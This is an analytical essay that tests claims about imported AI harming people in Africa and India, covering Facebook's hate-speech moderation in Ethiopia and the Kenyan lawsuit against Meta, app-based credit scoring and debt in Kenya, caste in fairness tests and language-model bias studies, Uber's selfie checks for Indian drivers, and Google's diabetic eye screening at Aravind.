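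Facebook approved all 12 ads. A spokesperson said the ads should not have been approved, that the company had invested heavily in Ethiopia, and that "both machines and people make mistakes". A week later Global Witness submitted two more, and Facebook approved those within hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facebook fails again to detect hate speech in ads* (2022) reported the results that June, at least seven months after Meta announced its Amharic classifier.

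The test used only 14 advertisements, but if Facebook had been catching even one in five, the chance of all 14 being approved would have been about 4%. The examples should also have been easy to detect. People had already reported the first 12 as posts, and seven of those posts were no longer on the platform, so Facebook had probably already judged much of this exact wording to be hateful.

The test has limits. Facebook told Global Witness that it holds advertisements to a stricter standard than posts, and Global Witness inferred that Facebook must be even worse at catching hateful posts. That does not follow if different software checks posts and advertisements. Words inside an image are also harder to check than ordinary text, because software must first recognise the letters.

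The test had no comparison with English, but later tests did. WHYY's *In a 3rd test, Facebook still fails to block hate speech* reports on advertisements that the same groups submitted in Kenya in English and Swahili. The advertisements mentioned beheadings and rape and compared people to donkeys and goats. Facebook first rejected the English versions for profanity and bad grammar, then approved them after Global Witness fixed those problems. Around the November 2022 midterm elections in the United States, Global Witness and researchers at New York University submitted 20 advertisements in English and Spanish containing death threats against election workers, and Facebook approved 15.

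Fifteen of 20 is not reliably different from 14 of 14 in samples this small. The advertisements are therefore good evidence that Facebook's checks were poor, but weak evidence that language was the reason. If a check fails in California as well as in Addis Ababa, its use in Ethiopia did not cause the failure. The same failure can still do more harm in Ethiopia, where people were acting on such threats in 2022.

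The signs of a language problem are stronger in Arabic. Politico reported in 2021 that, according to an internal document, Facebook's software for finding terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. In 2024 Mona Elswah, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology in Washington, studied the moderation of Maghrebi Arabic and Swahili by surveying users and interviewing moderators. Moderators in North Africa told her that they had to judge posts from other Arab countries in dialects they did not understand. Surveys and interviews cannot give an error rate, but these show that companies mistakenly assign work as if Arabic were one language. Hiring more moderators would not fix this unless each post went to someone who spoke its dialect.

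The Arabic cases also show a risk in demanding more moderation. A poor classifier with a low threshold for removal would delete posts by people documenting a massacre along with posts by people calling for one, so the Ethiopian evidence alone is not enough reason for Facebook to build a classifier for every language as fast as it can.

### The suit in Nairobi

Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court on 14 December 2022. Tekle is an Ethiopian who works for Amnesty in Kenya. Facebook posts had falsely called him a TPLF agent, and he says he cannot safely go home. Amnesty has joined the case as an interested party, so its report on Ethiopia comes from an ally of the claimants.

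Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025) lists changes to the algorithm and more moderators as separate demands. The claimants also want Meta to pay into a fund for victims. Amnesty put the fund at $1.6 billion in 2023, and allAfrica's *Kenya* put it at $2.4 billion after the 2025 ruling.

Meta asked the court to throw the case out. Its lawyer argued that Meta is an American company with no employees or infrastructure in Kenya, that the events took place in Ethiopia, and that the Kenyan constitution does not apply abroad. She added that Facebook's terms of service require disputes to go to courts in California, and that the contractor in Nairobi had stopped moderating for Meta in March 2023. The claimants replied that they were suing over human rights, not a contract. They also said reviewers in Nairobi had been responsible for moderating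 the posts about Abrham's father when he reported them.

On 3 April 2025, in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), Justice L. N. Mugambi of the High Court of Kenya rejected Meta's request. He held that the court could consider what moderators in Kenya did or failed to do, even if the effects were felt in another country. He also asked the Chief Justice to appoint a bench of at least three judges because the case raises unsettled questions, including how far a platform is answerable when its AI leads to human rights violations and whether Meta's algorithms intentionally treat some regions worse than others. He made no finding on whether Meta had done anything wrong, and noted that courts strike out a claim only when it is plainly hopeless.

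The ruling fits the complaint about content review better than the complaint about the ranking system. The court's connection to the case came from reviewers in Nairobi, but engineers in California design the ranking system, and Meta argues that a Kenyan court could not enforce an order to change it. The ruling could also affect where companies employ reviewers. If employing them in a country exposes a company to that country's courts, the company has a reason to put them elsewhere. The Guardian reported in 2025 that a contractor was moderating for Meta in Ghana.

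Nearly four years after the claimants filed, no court has heard the evidence on what Facebook did. Meta has appealed against the ruling on jurisdiction, and Goldberg reported in mid-October 2026 that the Court of Appeal had not yet decided. The High Court scheduled a hearing for 12 November on Meta's objections to new evidence the claimants want to add. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government, which wants outsourcing jobs, has effectively taken Meta's side.

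### Fewer automatic deletions since 2025

Gathimba writes that the truce that ended the war in November 2022 has collapsed, so Facebook's moderation in Ethiopia matters again. Meanwhile, Meta has moved towards deleting less. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced the end of the company's fact-checking programme in the United States, a change that did not directly affect African languages.

Another change announced the same day matters more for them. Meta said that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. It also raised the threshold for deleting a post, so the systems would need to be more confident before doing so. For less serious violations, Meta would wait for a user to report the post.

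This may be sensible where classifiers make many mistakes, as they did in Arabic, and an open call for murder should still count as serious. But a post like the first one about Meareg Amare, which falsely accused him and gave his place of work, could easily be among those reviewed only after someone reports them. The safety of the person named then depends on how quickly an Amharic reader reviews the report. EU law obliges Meta to publish how many reviewers it has for each of the EU's official languages. Without similar figures for Amharic and Oromo, Ethiopians cannot tell whether a report would get a faster answer now than in 2021.

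## App loans in Kenya

Unlike Facebook's moderation software, which had too little data from Ethiopians to moderate their posts, lending software in Kenya learns from a great deal of data on Kenyans. Birhane argues that apps run from California, such as Tala and Branch, profit from keeping poor people in "perpetual debt". Her criticism is of this business model rather than of the software's accuracy. The phrase comes from *Perpetual Debt in the Silicon Savannah* (Donovan and Park, 2019), which describes Kenyans who borrow from one app to repay another.

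The apps offer digital credit: small, short-term loans that software approves automatically and lenders pay out by phone. The phone company Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa launched the first such product, M-Shwari, in Kenya in 2012. It runs on M-Pesa, Safaricom's service for sending money by phone. Tala and Branch came later. In 2025 the World Bank estimated that 32% of Kenyan adults borrow from mobile-money providers.

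The Californian apps have the smaller share of this market. *Digital credit providers, regulatory frameworks, and structural power*, by Upadhyaya, Weitzberg and Bonyo, cites estimates from 2019 and 2020 that Safaricom and its partner banks controlled more than 80% of it. Birhane objects to Safaricom too, because the British company Vodafone held 40% of its shares when she wrote. But the Kenyan government held 35%, and the Commercial Bank of Africa, one of Safaricom's partners, was part of the Kenyatta family's business empire. Kenya therefore has both foreign and largely local lenders doing much the same thing, and comparing them makes it easier to see how much being foreign matters.

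### From phone records to a credit score

Few Kenyans have a formal credit history, so lenders need another way to predict who will repay. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2019) shows how phone records can help. The data came from a phone company in South America, but Björkegren and Grissen say that digital lenders elsewhere use similar methods. The company had moved 7,068 customers from prepaid plans to monthly bills, which are a form of credit, and 11% of them defaulted. It had chosen people with good, bad and missing credit histories, which is useful because lenders normally never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid.

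The records included the time and length of each call, the phone mast used, and a code for the other person, but not the content of calls or texts. From each customer's calls, texts and other events, Björkegren and Grissen calculated measures such as calls per day and minutes per contact. They then summarised each measure by its average, spread, trend and rhythm, which produced about 5,500 features per customer. Phone use that repeats every month may indicate a salary, and very uneven use may indicate trouble managing money.

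One of their models was a logistic regression, which has the form:

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a feature, and each b is that feature's weight. Training sets the weights to fit what past customers did. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the terms in the inner brackets add up to −2 for a typical customer, which gives her a 12% probability of default. If erratic phone use adds 0.7 to that sum, the probability rises to 21%, and a lender that rejects everyone above 20% will turn her down.

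The usual measure of accuracy is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For customers with credit-bureau records, models based on phone data scored between 0.61 and 0.76, while models based on the bureau's data scored between 0.51 and 0.57. The phone models did about as well for people with no bureau record.

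The phone model is useful to a lender but far from perfect. Among customers with bureau records, if the company had accepted only the half that a cautious version of the model rated safest, 8.3% of those accepted would have defaulted, compared with 9.7% if it had chosen them using the bureau's data. Roughly a third or more of all the defaulters would still have got credit.

The models also lost accuracy quickly. When Björkegren and Grissen trained the logistic model on earlier customers and tested it on later ones, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, an example of dataset shift within one country over a short time. Versions that compared customers only with others who had switched in the same week declined less, but they were less accurate to begin with.

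M-Shwari's credit score uses Safaricom's records. *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri, 2019) lists some of the inputs, including how much airtime a customer buys, how many days she has almost none left, her average M-Pesa balance and how many people she sends money to. Tala and Branch cannot see Safaricom's records, so their apps collect data from the borrower's smartphone, including calls, mobile-money spending and travel routines. Tala's chief executive has said that people who list their contacts by both first and second names are more likely to repay.

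Such details may matter less than the companies suggest. In *Knowledge/Seizure* (2022), a data scientist in the industry told Donovan and Park that after the early analysis, a few signs of wealth, such as spending on airtime or owning an iPhone, are nearly enough.

The lender then learns about borrowers from how they repay. A first M-Shwari loan may be as small as 100 Kenyan shillings (KSh), about $1, and the limit rises when the borrower repays on time. Starting small lets the lender test borrowers at little cost and collect fees before it risks much. At 15% a month, for example, seven $10 loans earn $10.50 in fees in a month, enough to cover the loss of an eighth.

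### What a 7.5% fee costs in a year

M-Shwari charges a "facilitation fee" of 7.5% on a 30-day loan, so someone who borrows KSh 1,000 owes KSh 1,075 a month later. If she keeps reborrowing the KSh 1,000 for a year and pays each KSh 75 fee out of pocket, the annual rate is about 91% (7.5% × 365/30). If she could borrow the fees as well, she would owe about KSh 2,410 after a year (1,000 × 1.075^(365/30)), an effective rate of 141%.

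For 2021, Upadhyaya and colleagues give annual rates of 49% for KCB M-Pesa (another product of Safaricom and a bank), 180% for Tala and Branch, and 442% for the app KopaCash.

An annual rate is a poor guide to harm on its own. Many of M-Shwari's first users were market women who borrowed in the morning to buy stock and repaid at night. A fee of 7.5% for one day is more than 2,700% a year, yet the trader still profits if she makes more than 7.5% on her goods. The same fee is much harder to bear for someone who borrows to buy food and will need to buy more next month. In a 2019 national survey that Donovan and Park cite, 67% of digital borrowers had borrowed for basic personal consumption and only 5% to invest in farming or a business.

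"Repeated debt" would be more accurate than "perpetual debt", because a lender loses money on a debt that is never repaid and profits from customers who repay and borrow again. The two may feel much the same to someone who is short of money every month. Safaricom's loans had a repayment rate of 94% in 2018. If the other 6% of the money were lost entirely, the lenders would need a fee of about 6.4% to break even, just under what M-Shwari charged. Lenders without Safaricom's data and collection system had a repayment rate of only 71%. On the same assumption, they would need about 41% per loan, far more than the 15% a month that Tala and Branch charged. Presumably their actual losses were smaller, because many of the defaults were on tiny first loans or the borrowers paid something in the end.

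### Blacklists and calls to the boss

By mid-2020 Kenya's credit bureaus had blacklisted more than three million borrowers, many for debts of less than $10. Some employers and landlords now check these records, so someone who misses a payment on a tiny loan can lose out on a job or a home. Borrowers also complained of errors they could not get corrected.

Lenders without Safaricom's reach pressured people instead. Okash, an app owned by the Norwegian software company Opera, took borrowers' contact lists and called their parents, friends and bosses to shame them into paying. The practice continued after 2019. Global Voices' *Kenyan money lending apps invade borrowers’ privacy to recover debts* (2024) describes demeaning messages over small sums and apps that still asked for access to contacts, call logs and texts. Shaming harms borrowers regardless of how the loan affected their finances,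 and lenders can do it without AI, using only a list of phone numbers.

Donovan and Park drew their evidence on debt from more than a decade of research in Kenya, including interviews with 25 borrowers in 2019. A man in Meru at one point used five apps because his salary did not cover his rent and his obligations to relatives. A student kept their phone face down so that nobody would see the reminders. One Nairobi resident said that the apps "give you money gently, and then they come for your neck". These interviews are good evidence that the cycle of debt exists and of how it works, but 25 people are too few to estimate how many Kenyans are caught in it.

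The available numbers are hard to interpret. In a 2019 survey, 51% of respondents said they had sold assets, borrowed more or cut spending on food to pay off a loan, but that figure may include loans from banks and relatives. By contrast, in Bharadwaj and colleagues' survey of M-Shwari customers, completed in January 2017, about half of the respondents' households had taken a loan of some kind, but only 2.6% of all respondents reported one for paying off other debt. Borrowing to repay debt may have become more common since then, because digital lending expanded rapidly.

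### Effects on borrowers

People who borrow heavily may already have been in trouble before they took out loans. To separate this from any effect of the loans themselves, three studies compare people who could get a digital loan with similar people who could not.

M-Shwari scores each new customer and at first lends only to those above a cut-off. People just above and just below it are much alike, except that those above can borrow immediately, so Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the two groups to measure the effect of access to loans. They phoned 6,000 people with scores near the cut-off, at least 18 months after they had opened their accounts, and reached 4,136. Those just above the cut-off were about 11 percentage points more likely to have a loan of any kind. After a setback such as an illness or a lost job, 68% of households below the cut-off went without something they would normally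 have paid for, and the share was 6.3 percentage points lower among those above it. The loans had no clear effect on savings, assets or total consumption, and interest payments were small compared with household spending.

That is a real benefit from a product that Birhane presents as extraction. But the study has two weaknesses. People below the cut-off could qualify later by saving, and 21% of them had an M-Shwari loan by the time of the survey, compared with 34% of those above it, so the study partly compares earlier access with later access. Financial Sector Deepening Kenya, which funded the study, had also helped to design M-Shwari.

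*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in Nigeria of a smartphone loan app more like Tala or Branch. The lender charged 15% to 22% a month. It approved a random half of 46,937 new applicants regardless of credit score and applied its usual cut-off to the rest. The researchers surveyed 1,618 of the applicants about three months later. Automatic approval improved well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, a large effect that came mostly from less depression. The trial ruled out large effects, positive or negative, on income, spending or the ability to cope with shocks.

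The result is surprising for such expensive loans, and I expect critics to question who answered the phone survey. The 1,618 respondents were about 3% of the applicants, and people with bad experiences may have been less willing to take part. The lender also charged no late fees, which removes one way for a small debt to grow.

In Malawi, late fees were the main problem. *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2023) studied Kutchova, a loan from the phone company Airtel and a local bank that cost 10% for 15 days. The published terms mentioned a late fee of 2.5%, but the actual fee was 12.5%, with another 10% after a further 15 days. Borrowers repaid only 38% of loans in full and on time, and did not repay 11% at all.

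Even so, Brailovskaya and colleagues found no sign that access made people feel worse off. They compared customers on either side of a credit-score cut-off, as in the M-Shwari study. Of those just below it, 55% were satisfied with their finances, and the share was 12 percentage points higher just above it. Most other measures of financial security were also slightly better, but chance could explain those differences. Borrowers took out only about $6 in total, on average, over nine months.

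The researchers also ran an experiment in which some customers got a 15-minute phone lesson on the loan's costs and risks. The lesson improved their knowledge but made them slightly more likely to borrow, and the share who defaulted at least once over the next nine months rose by 1.6 percentage points from 19.7%. Perhaps customers had thought the loans were even more expensive. The lesson gave the published late fee because the researchers did not yet know the real one.

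These studies make it hard to argue that digital loans generally hurt borrowers, but they provide much less evidence about long-term debt. The Nigerian survey took place after three months, and the Malawian study covered about nine. The M-Shwari study lasted longest, but it covered one of the cheaper products, at a time when that product accounted for 93% of the digital loans in the sample. None of the three studies tested Tala or Branch, or the effects of having access to five lenders at once. A survey of this size could also find an average benefit even if one in fifty borrowers ended up blacklisted and selling furniture, as long as most got through a bad month more easily.

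### Licences since 2022

Until 2021, Kenyan banking law did not cover lenders that took no deposits, such as Tala and Branch. Parliament then gave the Central Bank of Kenya the power to license them, and the bank issued rules in March 2022. They forbid lenders from using a customer's contacts to chase a debt. Google later barred loan apps from reading contacts and, in Kenya, allowed loan apps in its store only from lenders that had applied for a licence. In September 2023 the country's data protection commissioner fined Mulla Pride, the company behind two loan apps, about KSh 3 million for using people's contact details to send threatening messages.

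Licensing has been slow. By March 2024 the central bank had licensed 51 of 480 applicants, and the others could keep lending while they waited. By June 2025 it had licensed 126. A law passed in December 2024 extended the central bank's powers to lenders that take no deposits, whether or not they work through an app.

The bigger gap is that the 2021 law did not apply to M-Shwari, KCB M-Pesa or Fuliza, Safaricom's very popular overdraft. The central bank already supervised the banks behind them, though more to keep the banks solvent than to protect their customers. Upadhyaya and colleagues found no evidence that Safaricom or its partner banks had lobbied for the exemption. They argue that the companies did not need to, because the state depends on their taxes and politicians thought of the problem as "rogue lenders", often foreign ones, in an otherwise healthy market. Birhane's focus on California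 has the same weakness, because it directs attention to the lenders with the worst reputation rather than those with most of the customers.

### Whose problem the model solves

App lenders in Kenya train their models on Kenyan borrowers and see within weeks whether a prediction was right, so this is not a case of a model built for one country working poorly in another. Tala and Branch expanded to other markets, such as Mexico and India, after growing in Kenya, so that problem would more likely appear in those later markets.

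The models may still serve borrowers badly, because they predict whether a loan will make money for the lender rather than whether it will help the borrower. In Malawi, the scoring firm ranked customers by "predicted profitability". Brailovskaya and colleagues suspect this meant the likelihood of repayment, but they point out that the most profitable customers were those who paid late and incurred extra fees. A model trained to find such customers could be very accurate and do a lot of damage. A firm in Nairobi would have the same reason to build one as a firm in California.

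Tala and Branch charged about twice as much as M-Shwari, more likely because Safaricom controls the payment system than because Tala and Branch are foreign-owned. When a Fuliza customer receives money through M-Pesa, Safaricom takes what she owes before she can spend it. Tala can only message borrowers who don't repay and report them to a credit bureau, so it has to charge more to cover its losses. Birhane is right that foreign ownership affects where the profits go, but it does not explain much of what happens to borrowers.

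The loan terms and weak regulation explain more of the harm. A government can ban hidden late fees, blacklisting over a few dollars and calls to a borrower's boss without changing the model. Donovan and Park think the deeper cause is that many Kenyans regularly run out of money before they are next paid. They doubt that better information would help, and the results of the phone lessons in Malawi support their view. Price caps can also go wrong. In 2016 Kenya limited bank interest to four percentage points above the central bank's rate, or 14.5% at the time. Banks turned away small borrowers, many of whom went to digital lenders. M-Shwari's owners successfully argued in court that they charged a fee, not interest. Parliament later repealed the cap.

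Still, a borrower's need for money and the harm a loan does her can have different causes. Someone short of cash mid-month will borrow from somewhere, and she is better off if the lender cannot phone her employer. The software matters mainly because it makes a $5 loan cheap enough for lenders to offer. Such loans help people in an emergency but also tempt them to borrow every month.

### Savings groups and other local lending

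Birhane also claims that Western-led digital finance damages older local ways of borrowing, which she says worked in harmony with local norms and "mutual compassion". Donovan and Park give a more practical reason to value them. Friends and relatives can renegotiate when things go badly, and most of them are lenders at some times and borrowers at others, whereas an app lender never borrows from its customers.

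The M-Shwari study is the best test of this claim in Kenya, and it found no displacement of other credit. People who could borrow from M-Shwari were about as likely as others to have loans from savings groups, credit cooperatives, moneylenders, friends or family. In Nigeria, Björkegren and colleagues did find a modest shift away from informal credit among people whom the app approved automatically.

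The Kenyan result is weaker than it looks because only about 6% of the people surveyed had a loan from a savings group, so a small decline would have been hard to detect. More importantly, people on both sides of the cut-off lived in the same towns and may have belonged to the same groups. If M-Shwari had weakened those groups for everyone, people on both sides would still have looked alike. Digital loans can also become part of the older system, since some borrowers pass the money on to relatives in need and others ask relatives for help with repayment. To find out whether savings groups have suffered, researchers would have to compare the groups' membership and lending before and after 2012, in places where digital loans spread early and places where they spread late.

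## Imported AI in India: fairness methods, driver face checks and eye screening

Birhane's reasons for expecting imported AI to fail in Africa do not depend on anything unique to the continent. If they are sound, they should also hold in India, which uses AI from many of the same companies. India also has a huge software industry, so a shortage of programmers is unlikely to explain why an imported tool works badly there or why nobody fixes it.

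Some of the best evidence comes from five researchers at Google. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) examined whether the usual methods for checking that AI treats people fairly work in India, since researchers had developed these methods mostly in and for the West. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers, 24 of them based in India, and reviewed Indian AI systems and policies since 2009. The interviewees had spent at least ten years working with marginalised communities or on social justice, so they know a lot about how systems go wrong, but their accounts cannot show how often it happens.

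### Missing data, low standards and too much trust

Indian data often gives a distorted picture of Indians. About half the population had no internet access at the time, mainly women, villagers and Adivasis (India's indigenous peoples). Several interviewees worried about apps that rate neighbourhood safety. Middle-class users supply most of the reports, and they tend to mark slums, Muslim areas and the areas of Dalits (whom higher castes long treated as untouchable) as unsafe. This could lead to heavier policing in those areas.

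The data may also be wrong about the people it does include. A husband may answer a surveyor's questions for his wife, and the surveyor records his answers as hers. One interviewee had studied women who expected lenders' software to give them lower scores, so they borrowed in the names of male relatives and repaid the loans. A model trained on those records would attribute the women's reliability to the men.

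Interviewees also thought that AI companies hold themselves to lower standards in India than in the West, especially in handling complaints. One described a blind passenger who wanted to pay electronically, but the driver insisted on cash and drove off. The passenger had no way to report it. Companies sometimes recognised a problem only after an activist contacted their staff directly. Foreign firms were not the only ones at fault. In Nagpur and Panchkula, Dalit sanitation workers had to carry trackers with a camera, a microphone and GPS, and some women avoided the toilet for fear of the camera.

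The third finding is that Indian officials, journalists and the public trusted AI too readily. In January 2020, Delhi's police arrested more than a thousand protesters with the help of face recognition that reportedly had very low accuracy and could not tell boys from girls. Officials defended the software by saying it "does not see faith". Few people outside the government could check this, because researchers rarely got access to the data or the results, and technology journalists mostly covered product launches and investments.

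These findings support Birhane's argument only in part. Many of the cases involve Indian police, cities and engineers, and the interviewees said most of the engineers are men from privileged castes. An engineer in Bangalore who has never faced caste discrimination may understand a Dalit street sweeper's life little better than an engineer in California does. The interviews are good evidence that distance between makers and users causes harm, but that distance can exist within one country.

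### A model that passes by gender and fails by caste

A common fairness test, called equal opportunity, compares a model's mistakes across groups. A lending model passes if, among people who would have repaid, it rejects the same share in every group. The calculation is the same in any country, but someone has to choose the groups, and American researchers usually choose race and gender. American racial categories would put nearly everyone in an Indian sample under "Asian", so a test by race would have almost no one to compare them with.

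The divisions that matter more in India include religion and caste. Caste is a hereditary rank that still affects whom people marry, what work they do and how others treat them. Dalits are about 17% of the population and Muslims about 14%. In this made-up example, 1,000 people apply for a loan, and all of them would repay it. A fifth of the men and a fifth of the women are Dalits. The table shows how many applicants the model wrongly turns down.

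| | Dalits | Other castes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 of 100 (30%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 70 of 500 (14%) |
| Women | 30 of 100 (30%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 70 of 500 (14%) |
| Total | 60 of 200 (30%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

The model passes the gender test because it wrongly turns down 14% of men and 14% of women. But it turns down reliable Dalits three times as often as other reliable applicants. The gender totals don't show this because Dalits make up the same share of men as of women. The test could miss a gap between Muslims and Hindus in the same way.

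An auditor has to know people's caste to test for caste discrimination, but datasets rarely record it. Surnames are a clue, but Sambasivan and colleagues found no large collection of Indian names comparable to the census data that American researchers use. Skin tone is only weakly related to caste. An Indian postcode can contain both a slum and expensive houses, so postcodes are less informative than in America, where segregation made neighbourhoods more uniform. Asking people their caste is risky because a lender that records it to test for discrimination could also use it to discriminate.

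Quotas also complicate fairness tests. India's constitution allows "reservations", which set aside places in education and public jobs for Dalits, Adivasis and other groups. A college that fills its quota by accepting lower marks from Dalits will make different kinds of mistakes for different castes, so it could fail an equal-error test for doing what the law requires. Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that replacing race with caste in a standard test is not enough. They are right about colleges, but that change would have found the problem with the lender in the example, which has no quota.

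### Caste bias in language models

Researchers have recently begun to test language models for caste bias, with mixed results. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models short scenes about a "Person A" and a "Person B", followed by questions that the scenes did not answer, such as which of them was a criminal. The right reply was that nobody could know. The scenes only hinted at the people's identities, for example by having one of them wear a janeu, a sacred thread associated with Brahmins, the highest-ranking caste.

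The bias score combines how often a model guesses with how often its guesses follow the stereotype:

bias = share of questions guessed × (2 × share of guesses that fit the stereotype − 1)

A model that guesses on 80 questions out of 100 and picks the stereotype in 70 of them scores 0.8 × (2 × 70/80 − 1) = 0.6. The eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also averaged 0.6 for caste bias. They averaged 0.43 for wealth, 0.30 for age and 0.11 for religion. Two cheap commercial models showed less caste bias, with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku scoring 0.23 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scoring 0.15.

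When Vedula and colleagues added fairness instructions and five worked examples to the prompt, the open-weight models' bias on gender, region, religion and wealth nearly disappeared, but their caste bias score fell only to 0.23. This suggests that methods developed for other kinds of bias work less well on caste. The comparison is not exact, because the caste questions came from a separate Indian collection and only ten people checked the caste hints.

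Indian-built models can have the same problem. Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Sima AIunty*, took 200 real profiles from the Indian marriage site Shaadi.com, varied the caste and income, and had five models rate each match. The models rated matches within a caste up to about 30% higher than matches between castes, with an extra penalty for Dalits. BharatGPT, a model made in India for Indian languages, also gave Dalits lower ratings.

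These ratings are hard to interpret because the prompt told the model to take the view of someone from a "traditional family". Only about 5% of Indian marriages crossed caste lines, according to a 2012 survey, so even an accurate prediction of such a family's reaction would favour matches within a caste. Whether this does harm depends on whether the model is used, for example, to tell a novelist what a traditional family might think or to decide which profiles a marriage site shows first.

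Hiring is a more direct test of discrimination. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) put different names on 210 made-up résumés for 14 jobs in India and had four open-weight models, two Chinese and two American, score them. It found no statistically significant difference in scores between surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, the official categories for most Dalits and Adivasis, and other surnames. Earlier experiments found that human recruiters in India discriminate by caste, so a model with no average bias might be an improvement.

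Individual scores were less reassuring. For one weakened résumé, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 points and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78, although both had scored 85 with the full résumé. In another case, a different model scored the name from the reserved group 23 points higher. Roy and colleagues picked out these pairs after seeing the results, and some large gaps will occur by chance among thousands of scores. The gaps look more like arbitrariness than prejudice, but an applicant who loses a job because her surname arbitrarily lowered her score still has good reason to complain.

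Models may therefore have absorbed caste stereotypes from their training data without applying them consistently to decisions. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) gives a crude example. When asked to name a person who does manual scavenging, the illegal but persistent work of removing human waste by hand, xAI's Grok suggested "Ramesh Valmiki". Valmiki is a surname tied to communities forced into that work. The audit used only a few prompts, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It also notes that India has no binding requirement to test AI for caste bias. American companies may neglect caste because few of their critics at home raise it, but the Indian government could require them to test for it.

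### Selfies that lock drivers out

Since 2017 Uber has required its drivers in India to take selfies, sometimes several times a day, to confirm their identity. A mismatch temporarily blocks the account. The system, which Uber introduced in the United States in 2016, uses Microsoft's face-recognition software. Passengers reasonably want to know that the driver is the person Uber approved.

The software first finds the face in the selfie, then converts it into a set of points and compares them with those from the photograph on file. If they differ too much, it reports a mismatch. A new beard can hide the chin, and poor light makes the edges of the face hard to detect. Scratched cameras on cheap phones also cause errors. As with the X-ray software, a stricter threshold catches more impostors but also rejects more genuine drivers.

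Frequent checks make even a small error rate serious. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Uber said that the system had verified more than 99% of drivers in its American pilot. If a check recognises the right driver 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure over 100 checks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice, failures would probably cluster among people who drive at night or have bad cameras, so fewer drivers would have trouble, but those drivers would have it repeatedly.

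The journalist Varsha Bansal surveyed 150 Uber drivers while investigating the system for MIT Technology Review, in an article the Pulitzer Center republished as *Uber’s Facial Recognition Is Locking Indian Drivers Out of Their Accounts* (2022). Almost half said that a problem with a selfie had locked them out, temporarily or permanently. Many blamed a haircut, shaved head or beard, and about a quarter blamed poor light. Adnan Taqi, a driver in Mumbai who said he worked 18 hours at a stretch to make a living, lost access for 48 hours after taking a selfie at dusk, and days later lost it for a week. Santosh Kumar in Hyderabad would pull over under a streetlight when the app asked for a selfie after dark.

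Bansal's survey does not establish that half of Uber's roughly 600,000 Indian drivers have been locked out. In Pulitzer Center's *How I Investigated the Impact of Facial Recognition on Uber Drivers* (2023), she says she found respondents through unions, at an airport, by phone and with the help of journalism students. Drivers with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. She also removed people who reported a lockout but then described one unrelated to face recognition. They should have been counted as a "no", although there were too few of them to change the result much.

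Drivers also have to guess why they lost access. In 2021 a driver in Telangana said Uber's software had failed to recognise him after he shaved his head, but Uber India replied that he had repeatedly broken its rules. After Bansal's article came out, Uber disputed another driver's story, and the magazine removed it. Uber also said it never deactivates an account based on face recognition alone. At least two people look at each mismatch, in less than 25 seconds, and drivers get several warnings and can appeal.

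This reply leaves much of the problem unsolved. Human reviewers see the same dark or blurred selfie and have seconds to judge it. Drivers described appeals that took weeks. Taqi had to keep phoning a helpline, where staff told him the server was down. Uber India has also mentioned in-person help centres, but drivers who have to visit one still lose working hours. Uber could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many genuine drivers its system rejects, how long they wait and how many win their appeals.

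The evidence that the software works worse on Indian faces is weaker. Policy researchers Smriti Parsheera and Gaurav Jain ran four commercial systems on photographs of 32,184 Indian election candidates. Microsoft's did worst, finding no face in more than 1,000 photographs, or just over 3%. But finding a face is only the first step of Uber's check, and a comparison with faces from elsewhere is needed to show whether the software does worse on Indian ones. Parsheera said that lighting, camera angle and ageing could also explain the drivers' trouble. Uber says it regularly tests the system on people with different skin tones.

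Drivers for Ola, an Indian competitor, reported similar problems, and at least 35 drivers in Britain claimed that Uber had wrongly closed their accounts. The harm to drivers seems real, but neither foreign ownership nor poor fit with India fully explains it.

### Screening eyes at Aravind

Google's software for diabetic eye disease has done much better in India. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, and advanced disease often causes blindness if it isn't treated. Screening lets doctors treat the damage before patients lose their sight. A technician photographs the retina, and the software grades the disease from none to severe.

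Google trained the model on more than 130,000 photographs from one American collection and three Indian ones. In 2018 Google partnered with Aravind Eye Hospitals, a large Indian hospital group, and Verily, Google's sister company. Researchers tested the model at two Indian sites and published the results in 2019. The model found 89% of cases of moderate or worse disease at one site and 92% at the other. A health ministry or hospital could therefore judge it by its results on Indian patients rather than American ones.

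Aravind's staff then used the software in ordinary practice. To keep checking it, the partners drew a random sample of photographs about once a quarter for American eye specialists to grade. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 4,537 patients at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. The software found 97.0% of the cases in the two most advanced stages and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients. It rated the four cases it missed as moderate, which was still serious enough for a referral, so every patient in the sample with advanced disease was referred.

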